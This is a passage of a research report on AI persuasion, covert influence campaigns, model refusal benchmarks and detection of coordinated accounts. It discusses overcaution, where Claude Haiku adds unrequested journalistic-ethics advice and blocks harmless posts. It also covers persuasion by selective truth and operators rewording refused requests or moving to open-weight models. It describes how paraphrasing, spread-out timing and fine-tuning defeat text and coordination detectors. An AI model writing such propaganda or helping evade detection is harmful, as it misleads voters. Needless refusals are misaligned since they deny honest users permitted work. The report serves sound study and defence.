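An operator with a large supply of true claims may have little reason to lie. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it became slightly less persuasive, though the difference could be due to chance. The test was weak because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, across all their experiments, false claims were not associated with greater persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Lin's team similarly found no substantial gains among voters from "attempting to mislead", according to a passage quoted in King's College London's *Weaponising AI*.

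Conspiracy theories are a harder case because most of the true evidence is against them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for it. Belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, belief rose by 4.6 points, roughly two-thirds less than in the earlier experiments.

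Part of that cut came from conversations in which the model, confined to accurate information, failed to argue for the theory and often argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64 per cent of its original effect, largely by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. A model arguing for chemtrails, for instance, could dwell on real government secrecy and leave out the ordinary explanation for trails in the sky. *JANUS* (2026), a test of slanted communication by language models, traces the technique to earlier research on human communicators.

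Selective truth was nearly two-thirds as persuasive as unrestricted argument, even for theories that were overwhelmingly false. The gap should be smaller in ordinary politics, where each side has real evidence to select from. The comparison is inexact because about 6 per cent of the "accurate" model's claims in favour of the theories were still false, another language model did the fact-checking, and the two figures come from separately recruited groups.

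The same experiments also suggest that slant is harder to undo than false claims. After GPT-4o had argued freely for a theory, a second conversation rebutting its false claims lowered belief below its starting level, but a selective account may contain no false claims to rebut. Rand, who worked on both these experiments and the vaccine study, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

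Some evidence points the other way. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), persuaders tried to talk people into choosing particular answers, some of them wrong. Models made false statements in 51 per cent of conversations and misleading but true ones in 37 per cent. Persuaders, human or machine, relied on misleading statements without any false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. Lying is the obvious method when a question has one right answer and the persuader is arguing for a wrong one, but whether a tariff is good policy isn't that kind of question. Judges also agreed poorly about what counted as misleading, so they may have missed some cases.

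### Paid participants and scrolling readers

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to pay attention, and participants in Lin's study knew that the model would try to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for other purposes. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it. For the first four weeks, the chatbot had no instruction to argue about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against whatever view the user held on the policy, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening.

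At the end, another group had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

| | Eight weeks of covert slant | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Median words naming the policy, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The covert effect on attitudes was barely distinguishable from zero, and the effect on the hypothetical vote was indistinguishable from zero. There were few chances to influence users, because the subject came up in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. Four in ten users never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economics.

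The rarity of slanted conversations explains only part of the result. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who had at least one by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users with more openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as users with few, but their views did not shift any more.

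This experiment comes closer than any other to the covert use of slanted text, and the chatbot's remarks, at about 54 words, were roughly as long as a persona's comment. But someone reading comments under an article about electricity bills is already thinking about the topic, which the chatbot's users usually were not. Those users also had a month to build trust in the chatbot, which people don't have in a stranger on X. They still noticed something, as they rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it.

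Earlier Russian campaigns also seem to have had little effect. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues matched Americans' survey answers to their Twitter feeds from 2016. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and the users who saw the most were largely strong Republicans already. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting, though they could not rule out a small effect and studied only Twitter.

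### The argument that the fears are overblown

In a 2023 paper, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were "overblown". They said a larger supply would change little because supply had never limited how much misinformation people consumed. Most people see little of it, and those who consume a lot seek it out.

Simon has since accepted that models are persuasive, but *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says that getting someone's attention is much harder. The piece cites an estimate that a campaign spends $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades with a language model, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional means. By that estimate, language models cut the total by only roughly a quarter to a half, even though they make writing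 almost free, because reaching voters still costs money. Politology's spending in Africa followed the same pattern.

Tadepalli (2026) concludes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasion found in studies does not carry over to the real world. Tadepalli reasons that if it did, campaigns and intelligence agencies would be using it with visible results. But no one could detect a modest effect without comparing the electorate to one that had not been exposed.

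A better reply is that some operators can already reach an audience. Bogus Bylines got articles into outlets with large followings, and RT already had viewers when it started using Claude. The "overblown" argument is weaker for these operators than for the fifty invented Kenyans. Likewise, the most damaging story in the vaccine study was a mild one that reached millions through an established newspaper.

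Attitudes may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that models had sizeable effects on behaviour, but that these did not correlate with their effects on attitudes. In the contest with human experts, models were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to a charity. It is therefore risky to dismiss AI persuasion because opinions barely moved, or to predict votes from a shift on a 100-point scale.

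On present evidence, the sceptics are right to doubt that slanted posts change the minds of people who did not seek them out. Their case is weaker for long conversations that people choose to have, though very few influence operations have managed to start one.

### 2,000 views and 20 million

Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. A post in a feed gets less attention than an advertisement, so we assume that it changes the mind of one viewer in 2,000. Nobody has measured this figure, so the table shows how the total changes if it is ten times too high or too low.

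| Viewers who change their minds | Total at 2,000 views | Total at 20 million views |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.1 people | 1,000 people |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 person | 10,000 people |
| 1 in 200 | 10 people | 100,000 people |

One of the Moldovan posts that Anthropic matched to Claude's output had about 2,000 views on Telegram, so it could have changed about 2,000 minds at most. A post seen by 20 million people, less than half the audience of the *Tribune* story, would change 1,000 minds if it persuaded one viewer in 20,000. A post a hundred times as persuasive would change only ten minds if 2,000 people saw it.

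The larger totals need some deductions. If 20 million views come from 10 million people and half of them can vote in the election, the middle row falls from 10,000 to 2,500. If a third of the effect lasts a month, about 830 remain. Each voter who switches between two candidates changes the gap by two votes, so the post would decide the result only if the margin were below about 1,700 votes. Opposing messages would reduce the effect further.

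An operator could also reach 20 million views with 10,000 posts that get 2,000 each, provided that different people see them. This is the main reason to worry about text that is easy to produce in bulk. LKM Company's 8,913 articles would have come close, at nearly 18 million views, if each had found 2,000 real readers, but Anthropic saw little sign that they had.

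## Whether models refuse to write slanted political text

An operator who hopes to reach 20 million views with 10,000 small posts needs a model that will write all of them. Models differ greatly in how often they help spread harmful allegations from state propaganda, but they almost never refuse to argue one side of an ordinary political question.

### How InfoOps Bench scores a model

InfoOps Bench, which Quelle and colleagues released in July 2026, tests whether models will write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources. Each week its software collects about a million articles and posts and extracts specific claims. A language model then rates each claim from 1 to 10 for the harm it would do if it were false and many citizens believed it. A false report that the government was about to impose martial law would score 10. A second model searches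 mainstream news and fact-checking sites to see whether the claim is true. The test uses only high-harm claims, and its results exclude any that the second model labels true. Fifty claims go into the test each week, so a developer can't train a model to pass a fixed list.

Each model received every claim in four differently worded requests. The simplest asked only for a social media post, while the most elaborate cast the model as a news influencer or a campaigner. None mentioned where the claim came from or whether it was true. The models complied most often with the simplest request.

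A judge model, Mistral Small 3.1, then reads the responses. It marks a claim as "amplified" if the post makes it more harmful, for example by adding fake sources, "preserved" if the post restates it, and "attenuated" if the post drops most or all of the harmful parts. The integrity score is

integrity = 100 − (percentage amplified + percentage preserved)

The judge agreed with human labels 92.3 per cent of the time on whether a model had complied, and 84.6 per cent on the exact grade. The table gives results for ten of the 17 models, which came from eight companies. The last two columns come from separate control tests.

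| Model | Integrity score | Wrote a post (%) | Complied with harmless claims (%) | Complied with claims critical of China (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 91.0 | 19.1 | 70 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 86.8 | 55.8 | 70 | 83 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 74.7 | 52.8 | 88 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 55.5 | 100.0 | 95 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38.3 | 67.4 | 96 | 41 |
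| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 36.2 | 82.7 | 98 | 90 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 33.5 | 85.0 | 91 | 86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.4 | 75.7 | 96 | 18 |
| GLM 5.2 (Z.ai) | 24.4 | 86.9 | 99 | 92 |
| Ministral 14B (Mistral) | 9.3 | 99.9 | 96 | 98 |

A model's refusal rate does not measure its integrity, because a model can agree to write a post and still soften the claim. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time, but it softened the claim in 35 per cent of cases and never made one worse. Claude Opus 5 wrote a post more than half the time but passed on the claim at full strength in only 13 per cent of cases. The three Ministral models amplified more than 60 per cent of the claims. In an earlier run, Ministral 8B added an accusation about "turning deadly pathogens into weapons" that was not in the original.

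A model's size mattered much less than who made it. Mistral's models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) all scored between 9 and 12. NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* also found very large differences among the eight leading models it tested for use in disinformation.

All the claims and requests were in English. Safeguards tend to be weaker in other languages, so these scores probably overstate how well the models would do if the operator wrote in Bengali or Argentinian Spanish.

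### What a high score costs ordinary users

A model could score well just by avoiding politics. To check for this, Quelle and colleagues asked for posts about 50 harmless facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics. Claude Haiku 4.5, the top scorer, complied with only 70 per cent of the requests. Much of the shortfall came from posts where it added unrequested advice on journalistic ethics, which the judge counted as attenuation. Users could delete the advice, so this harms honest users less than refusing 30 per cent of requests would.

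Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Haiku relayed about 35 fewer propaganda claims in every hundred, and 25 fewer harmless ones. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what share of requests come from operators. Suppose a company receives 100,000 requests for political posts, of which 100 come from covert campaigns. At Haiku's rates, the model would block or weaken 91 of the operators' posts and almost 30,000 honest ones, or about 330 honest posts for every covert one. Even this estimate assumes that operators request claims as inflammatory as those in the benchmark, but many want something much milder.

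The trade-off varies between models. GPT-5.4 Mini, an older model no longer in the weekly test, complied with 96 per cent of requests for harmless claims and 34 per cent of requests for propaganda. It separated the two slightly better than Haiku did, and refused far fewer harmless requests.

A second control used 50 factual claims critical of China, including that the Tiananmen Square protests were violently suppressed. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 18 per cent of requests to promote these claims, compared with 96 per cent for the harmless facts. It was more than three times as likely to promote a harmful claim from state propaganda as a documented fact that embarrasses the Chinese government. Kimi K3's compliance fell from 88 to 24 per cent, partly because Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 requests. Compliance hardly changed for GLM 5.2, which is also Chinese.

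The harmless facts and the Chinese ones differ in how contentious they are as well as in subject. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, dealt with this problem by changing only the country in each request. Chinese models refused requests about China substantially more often than the same requests about foreign or fictional places. They also refused to help organise people more often than they refused to help express an opinion, even when the aim was a peaceful pro-government rally. Part of these models' integrity score therefore reflects censorship, which does not protect the public from propaganda.

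### One-sided essays about Swedish politics

InfoOps Bench selects for allegations that would do serious harm, so its results are little evidence of whether models would write a gloomy comment on electricity prices or a news story with a new emphasis. Its harmless facts don't test this either, because they are undisputed, such as who hosted the Olympics.

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, came much closer to testing mild slant before Sweden's election in September 2026. They combined each of 107 policy proposals, mostly from online quizzes that match voters with parties, with 77 writing tasks, including speeches, opinion pieces and social media captions. Of the three versions of each request, one was neutral, one called the policy a good idea and one called it a bad idea. For example, a model might have to write an argumentative essay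 on why Sweden would be wrong to adopt the euro.

Only 0.9 per cent of the six models' 146,350 usable responses were refusals. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused most often, at 2.9 per cent, and Mistral Large least, at 0.1 per cent. On average, the models took the requested side in 83 to 93 per cent of cases when asked to support a policy, and in 97 to 99 per cent when asked to oppose one. OpenAI's model did not take the requested side in about a sixth of the supportive requests, but it refused only 0.2 per cent of all requests, so in those cases it must usually have written something more balanced than the user wanted.

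The proposals included a ban on face veils in public and prison sentences for children, so bland subjects don't explain the low refusal rate. Another language model classified the responses. Human coders had not finished checking a sample, but the classifier would have to be very wrong for the true refusal rate to be high.

The gap between the two tests is clearest for Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the requested side in 91 per cent of the supportive Swedish tasks and 99 per cent of the hostile ones. On InfoOps Bench, the later Claude Sonnet 5 complied with only 10 per cent of the propaganda claims. The model versions and languages differ, but the main reason for the gap is probably that the Swedish tasks involve opinions and InfoOps Bench involves damaging allegations. This also fits the only refusal OpenAI mentions in the data centre case, which was of a request for insults aimed at a dissident.

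Bruinsma and colleagues didn't test whether models would refuse a request that looked more like a campaign, such as one for fifty versions of the same opinion from fifty invented people. *DeflectBench* (2026), which tested a different kind of request, suggests that presentation can matter a lot. It asked four models to write deliberately fallacious arguments, and refusals depended heavily on how the request was worded and hardly at all on the claim. When a request was openly political, two of the models usually refused and the other two almost never did.

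### What happened after ChatGPT refused

In mid-October 2025, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to work on a plan responding to Sanae Takaichi's criticism of human rights in Inner Mongolia, and ChatGPT refused. Several of the plan's six parts were ordinary political complaints about the cost of living, American tariffs and Takaichi's position on immigration. But the plan also called for fake social media accounts and for emails to Japanese politicians from people posing as foreign residents. Because the request itself included this deception, ChatGPT could refuse without judging whether the complaints were fair.

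According to OpenAI, the user returned at the end of the month with a status report on five topics, which broadly matched the original plan and left out only Inner Mongolia. According to the status report, the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support and launched several hashtags, one of which meant "right-wing symbiont".

OpenAI found that hashtag on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv from late October. Some of the accompanying pictures were fabricated, including one with Takaichi pasted into a photograph to allege a secret meeting with a nationalist leader. Another carried a complaint that American beef had taken over half of Japan's market. None of the material seemed to come from OpenAI's models.

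The refusal therefore delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most, and perhaps not at all. The campaign still failed. No YouTube video that OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular picture on Pixiv had 108. By the user's own account, platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. The unit's wider record was little better. One update counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or 0.3 per cent, received more than 300 shares or comments. (The same unit's harassment of dissidents may have done real damage, since the user described people who posted less or gave up.)

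The refusal probably didn't cause any of this. The operators had no audience in Japan, and ChatGPT's planning advice probably wouldn't have given them one.

The case was more useful as a source of information, because the user kept returning with paperwork until OpenAI banned the account. If the user had left for good after a refusal, OpenAI would not have seen that paperwork. Refusing a request can cause a company to lose track of an operation, which is a reason to investigate the account as well as block the request.

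### GoLaxy and the move to open-weight models

The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* recounts how, in April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of what seemed to be internal documents from a Beijing company called GoLaxy. The Salt Lake Tribune's *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025), an essay by Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson first published in the *New York Times*, draws on the documents to describe how GoLaxy collects social media posts, builds psychological profiles from them, and plans to have personas tailor their conversations to each person's profile. The company had files on at least 117 members of the US Congress. Its public AI platform works with DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model.

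GoLaxy denied having built a bot network or tools for profiling individuals. But when the *Times* asked for comment, parts of the company's website began to disappear, including a section on its government relationships.

Benson says in Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025) that the old limits of cost, scale and labour "no longer apply", but the documents don't establish that. They contain no examples of the personas' conversations. DeepSeek's R1 can't have powered the two campaigns they describe, in Hong Kong in 2020 and before Taiwan's election in January 2024, because DeepSeek didn't release it until January 2025.

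Ohlberg (2026) is more cautious in *Outsourcing Influence*. The fake accounts in the files were at an early stage, and fully autonomous systems still seem to be mostly in testing. People still run most such operations with management software. But Chinese companies are already making money by building R1 into their products, and Ohlberg expects it to help them abroad, where they have lacked staff who write foreign languages well. GoLaxy is one of many companies competing in this market. Even minor Chinese cities want contractors who can control thousands of fake accounts on Western platforms.

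DeepSeek's restrictions would hardly hinder GoLaxy. On InfoOps Bench, the two DeepSeek models complied with 62 and 67 per cent of the propaganda claims. They were far stricter about criticism of China, but GoLaxy has no reason to write that.

Individuals can use open-weight models too. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, ran three open-weight models with 24 to 30 billion parameters, and a small Google model from the Chrome browser, on ordinary hardware. Each model replied to 180 discussions on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, writing as eight personas that ranged from far left to far right. The persona description affected the 11,520 replies more than the choice of model did. Replies that had to answer someone else's argument kept more closely to the persona's ideology and were more often extreme.

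One of the three open-weight models also graded the replies, and no person rated them. The experiment shows that one person can run the whole process without a commercial service, but not that anyone would find the results convincing.

Olejnik concludes that defenders should concentrate on detecting campaigns instead of restricting access to models. This follows if people can always download a capable model, and the benchmark results suggest that they can. Ministral 3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, complied on 88 per cent of the propaganda claims with its safeguards in place.

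Most of the 26 operations counted earlier used ChatGPT or Claude for at least part of their work, presumably because these were better or more convenient, although Olejnik also reasoned that covert operators could not safely rely on a company that might discover them. Refusals and bans do hinder these operators, since a self-hosted model can be clumsier, as CopyCop found. But an operator who wants short, mild comments can use a much less capable model than one who wants to clone an activist, and so loses less by switching to a self-hosted one.

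### The case against judging slant

Some of this evidence supports the view that AI companies should not judge political slant at all. Refusing all one-sided writing would rule out most opinion columns. Refusing only "unfair" slant would require a standard of fairness, but Bruinsma and colleagues point out that political neutrality has several meanings that can conflict. A few companies would then decide which arguments their customers could get help with.

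Models' refusals are already uneven. In an example from *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to make what it called a blanket attack on Islam, offering narrower criticism instead. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models short biographies of imaginary users and found that Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate varied by 13 percentage points with the user's ideology and by 17 with the user's race.

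Outsiders would find it hard to notice such bias. Liu and colleagues observe that researchers can find and count deleted posts, but only the person who made the request sees a refusal. If a model refuses to write a draft for one campaigner, that campaigner may never learn that it wrote one for the other side.

A similar problem arises when someone asks for a strongly worded post and the model writes a milder one without explanation, because the company has then changed the user's political message. A warning that a claim is doubtful at least lets the user decide whether to use it. GPT-5.6 Sol gave such warnings in 62.5 per cent of its responses on InfoOps Bench.

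One reply is that companies can't avoid political judgement, because a model has to write something when the user doesn't specify a side. On the neutral Swedish requests, OpenAI's model usually wrote balanced text for 77 of the 107 proposals, while Grok usually wrote purely supportive text for 50. The companies could change both defaults. Phan and colleagues trained a small open-weight model to give opposing sides equal treatment and fuller help, and its helpfulness score rose from 52 to 95 per cent. Such training helps ordinary users of every party, but it would also make the model more useful to an operator working for any party.

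Companies can act against covert campaigns without deciding whose politics are fair. They can refuse to invent allegations or to help people pose as somebody else, whichever side benefits. The Takaichi plan was unacceptable by this standard because it used fake residents, and a plan to praise Takaichi through the same residents would have been too.

This narrower rule doesn't catch operators who leave the deception out of their requests, or who reword a request after a refusal, as the Malaysian operator did. Companies therefore still have to watch whole accounts. Models could also apply the rule more consistently. Claude, for example, wrote the Kenyan marketer's tweets even though the marketer was open about the pretence.

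## Detecting machine-written text and coordinated accounts

Because models will write one-sided political text for almost anyone, investigators often have to find a covert campaign after the text is written. They can check whether a machine wrote a post, or whether supposedly separate accounts are working together. Software now detects machine-written text well in long documents but much less reliably in short posts. Even correct detection is of limited use, because many honest people also write with AI.

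### How text detectors work

A language model writes by estimating how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far, and choosing among the likely ones. One family of detectors runs a finished text through a model and measures how predictable the wording was. The simplest score is the average log-probability of its n words:

score = (1/n) × Σ log p(wordᵢ | earlier words)

Some detectors use a language model to score how predictable the words in a text are. After "Hard-working families deserve", for example, a model gives "better" a high probability and "trombones" a very low one. A high score suggests that a machine wrote the text. The detector rarely has access to the model that wrote the text, so it uses another as a stand-in.

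The other family consists of classifiers that developers train on labelled examples of human and machine writing. A classifier can learn any difference between the two. In tweets, for instance, GPT-4o uses far more emojis than people do and mentions other accounts less often. But a classifier may do badly on text from a model that was not in its training data.

Both methods work poorly on short texts. If each word contributed independently to the score, the average over a 30-word post would be about five times as noisy as the average over a 750-word article.

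### Error rates on political posts

In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) tested detectors on the kind of text fake grassroots campaigns use. They generated 505,159 posts on 11 controversial topics and compared them with tweets from before March 2022. Humans wrote half the posts in each test, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. The table covers posts by GPT-4o.

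| How the model produced the posts | Accuracy of GPTZero, a commercial detector (%) | Accuracy of a classifier trained on the same kind of posts (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From a topic and a stance | 94.5 | 99.9 |
| Rewording a human tweet once | 68.7 | 90.0 |
| Rewording it three times in succession | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Writing ten variations on a human tweet | 62.3 | 86.7 |
| From a topic and a stance, after extra training on 2,000 real tweets | 49.4 | 71.6 |

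The second row is closest to the work of the Kenyan marketer, who often gave Claude draft tweets to polish. GPTZero did only moderately better than chance on that kind of text. It did no better than chance on text from the specially trained model, which cost no more than $26 to produce.

The last column is unrealistically favourable because a platform would not have labelled samples from an operator's private model. When Dawkins and colleagues trained the classifier on ordinary GPT-4o posts instead, its accuracy in the test with the specially trained version fell to 50 per cent. Human readers correctly identified 61 per cent of posts in the test with the ordinary model and 54 per cent in the test with the specially trained one.

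Detectors have since improved a great deal on longer texts. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that the commercial detector Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97 per cent of fully machine-written documents. Pangram wrongly flagged none of 9,687 human documents and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker. The documents averaged 751 words, so the results are relevant to fake news sites and invented columnists but provide little evidence about tweets. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, even the best model detected the machine's part only 81 per cent of the time.

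*Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026) reports that three detectors caught, on average, about three-quarters of machine-written social media posts in several languages, but only 67 per cent of those that best fitted the platform's style. Ukrainian posts were the hardest to catch and Hungarian ones the easiest.

Paraphrasing also makes it harder to tell whether a person or a machine wrote the first draft. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) describes a test in which software paraphrased both human and machine documents before a detector scored them. Before paraphrasing, the detector scored a random machine document higher than a random human one 95 per cent of the time. That fell to 81 per cent after paraphrasing, because much of what the detector measured then came from the paraphrasing software.

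These errors tend to favour people who try to hide their use of AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64 to 80 per cent of academic abstracts that AI had only lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 per cent. But when software disguised abstracts that AI had fully rewritten, more than 96 per cent escaped both detectors. Someone who uses AI only to correct grammar can therefore be easier to catch than an operator who disguises machine-written text.

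### People writing in a second language

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT existed. The share of manuscripts wrongly flagged as machine-written ranged from zero for the detector Binoculars to 100 per cent for a simple word-probability method. Fast-DetectGPT, a more refined method, flagged 25 per cent of the originals and 32 per cent after native speakers had edited them. For the classifier MAGE, editing cut the rate from 17 to 8 per cent.

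The median manuscript was 950 words long, so these rates don't carry over directly to social media posts, where they may be worse. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that Turnitin, which sells a detector, found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, and most posts are shorter than that.

Detectors also perform worse on ordinary web pages than on benchmarks. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested an openly available version of Pangram at a threshold that should have produced 1 per cent false alarms. The detector flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only control pages and 28.5 per cent of bilingual ones. Some control pages may have contained machine-written text, so the true error rates may be somewhat lower. In an election in a country like Moldova, where many people write in more than one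 language, a platform that relied on such a detector would suspect those people far more often than others.

### A perfect detector would still accuse the wrong people

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts about an election. A covert operation used a language model to write 10,000 of them, and honest users wrote the other 990,000, 20 per cent of them with AI help. The second column gives the results for a detector that never makes a mistake, and the third for one that catches 75 per cent of AI text and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human text.

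| Posts | Flags from a perfect detector | Flags from an imperfect detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 from the operation | 10,000 | 7,500 |
| 198,000 from honest users with AI help | 198,000 | 148,500 |
| 792,000 from honest users without AI | 0 | 39,600 |
| Total flagged | 208,000 | 195,600 |
| Share of flagged posts from the operation | 4.8% | 3.8% |

Even a perfect detector would raise the share by only one percentage point, because most of the flagged posts come from honest people who did use AI. A watermark would not change this, because honest users' text would carry one too.

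The result depends heavily on how common honest AI use is. If only 2 per cent of the other posts involved AI, a perfect detector would flag 29,800 posts, of which about a third would belong to the operation. That might be good enough for choosing which posts to investigate, but it would be a terrible basis for deleting them.

A platform could flag only text that seems to be entirely machine-written. This would spare some honest users and avoid a source of false accusations by detection software. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that both GPTZero and Pangram made far more false accusations when a verdict of "mixed" counted as AI use. But honest users may also post fully generated text, and an operator who drafts posts by hand and has a model vary them might escape detection.

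Machine authorship is more useful as one clue among several. One pensioner's machine-written complaint about electricity bills is weak evidence of coordination, but the evidence is stronger if fifty supposed pensioners start complaining in the same week, in text with the same machine habits, from accounts created on the same day.

### How investigators find coordinated accounts

Investigators usually begin by building a network that links each account to its actions, such as sharing a link or using a hashtag, as *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) describes. They then directly connect accounts that took the same actions. These connections are stronger when two accounts repeat the same action more often or behave more alike, according to *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025). Investigators can also connect accounts based on similar wording,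 close timing or shared web hosting. Finally, they look for tightly connected groups.

It is hard to decide how close together two accounts must post before the timing suggests coordination. Two accounts might share an article within four minutes because one person runs both, or because both owners read the news at breakfast. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) compares the observed timing with random timetables. One version of the test keeps each account's usual hours, so a shared breakfast habit doesn't count as suspicious. Another keeps the rise and fall in each article's popularity, so accounts aren't flagged for reacting to the same breaking story.

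This comparison gives a probability p that two independent accounts would act so closely together by chance. The researchers turn it into a score, −ln p − 1, which averages zero for unrelated pairs. If an operation has k accounts among n, their standard tests can reveal its presence when the average score inside the group exceeds the smaller of

√n / (k − 1) and √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1))

A small operation has to coordinate much more tightly than a large one to stand out. Among 10,000 accounts, an operation of 50 stands out only if its average score is above 2.04. At that score, chance would produce a match as close as the typical pair's only about one time in twenty. For an operation of 200, the threshold is 0.36, which corresponds to a match that chance would produce about one time in four.

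The tests did only moderately well on 26 known operations. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation, recall is the share of the operation's accounts that are flagged, and F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The best median F1 was 0.62, for the test that looked for accounts reposting the same posts, even though the researchers had given the method the number of accounts to find. Across the signals classed as easy in theory, median recall was 34 to 38 per cent.

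The method also found unusually tight clusters almost everywhere, whether or not they contained accounts from the operation. When Iannucci and colleagues pooled seven kinds of behaviour, the median precision was between 4 and 22 per cent, depending on how they modelled chance, so most accounts in the suspicious clusters were ordinary. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) tested a different combination of reposts, hashtags and links, which ranked an operation's account above an ordinary one about 75 per cent of the time. Results varied widely between operations, and those from Cuba and Venezuela were among the easiest to detect.

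### What happens when a language model varies the wording

Those tests used records of real campaigns, and researchers can rarely be sure they have identified every member of a real campaign. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided this problem by adding invented campaigns to real messages from up to 195 Telegram channels about the wars in Gaza and Iran. An open-weight model wrote the posts for 5 to 20 campaign channels, which each also published ten ordinary posts a day as cover. Nothing went onto Telegram itself. Each figure in the table is the probability that a detector ranks a campaign channel above an ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

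| Clue | When it worked | When it weakened or failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical text | Copied posts: 1.00 | Reworded posts: 0.36–0.53 |
| Timing | All posts within five minutes: 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours: 0.42–0.54 |
| Shared links | Posts with the same link: 1.00 | Posts without links: no use |
| Shared words and phrases | Reworded posts naming the same organisation: 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims: 0.74–0.80 |
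| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day: 1.00 | One vague post a day: 0.87–0.94 |

Varied wording defeats a search for copied text but does not hide synchronised posting. An operator can hide that by spreading the posts out. A shared server is probably harder to disguise, because separating seventy websites means arranging hosting for each one. None of the detectors in this experiment used hosting data.

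The 0.87 in the last row looks better than it is. When set to find eight of ten campaign channels, the detector based on meaning wrongly flagged at most 0.3 per cent of the 195 ordinary channels, or less than one channel, for campaigns with four posts a day. For the quietest campaign, it wrongly flagged 16.6 per cent, or about 32 channels, so only about 20 per cent of the channels it flagged would belong to the campaign.

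Operators can also learn from being caught. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) simulated accounts that posted software-generated text and adjusted their timing, emotion and reposting to escape detection. A detector trained only on archived Twitter campaigns missed 43 per cent of these accounts and wrongly flagged 12 per cent of genuine ones. An improved detector trained against the simulated accounts missed 15 per cent and wrongly flagged 10 per cent.

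The improved detector caught 85 per cent of fake accounts. In a test with equal numbers of fake and genuine accounts, about 89 per cent of the accounts it flagged would be fake. If only one account in a hundred were fake, that share would fall to about 8 per cent.

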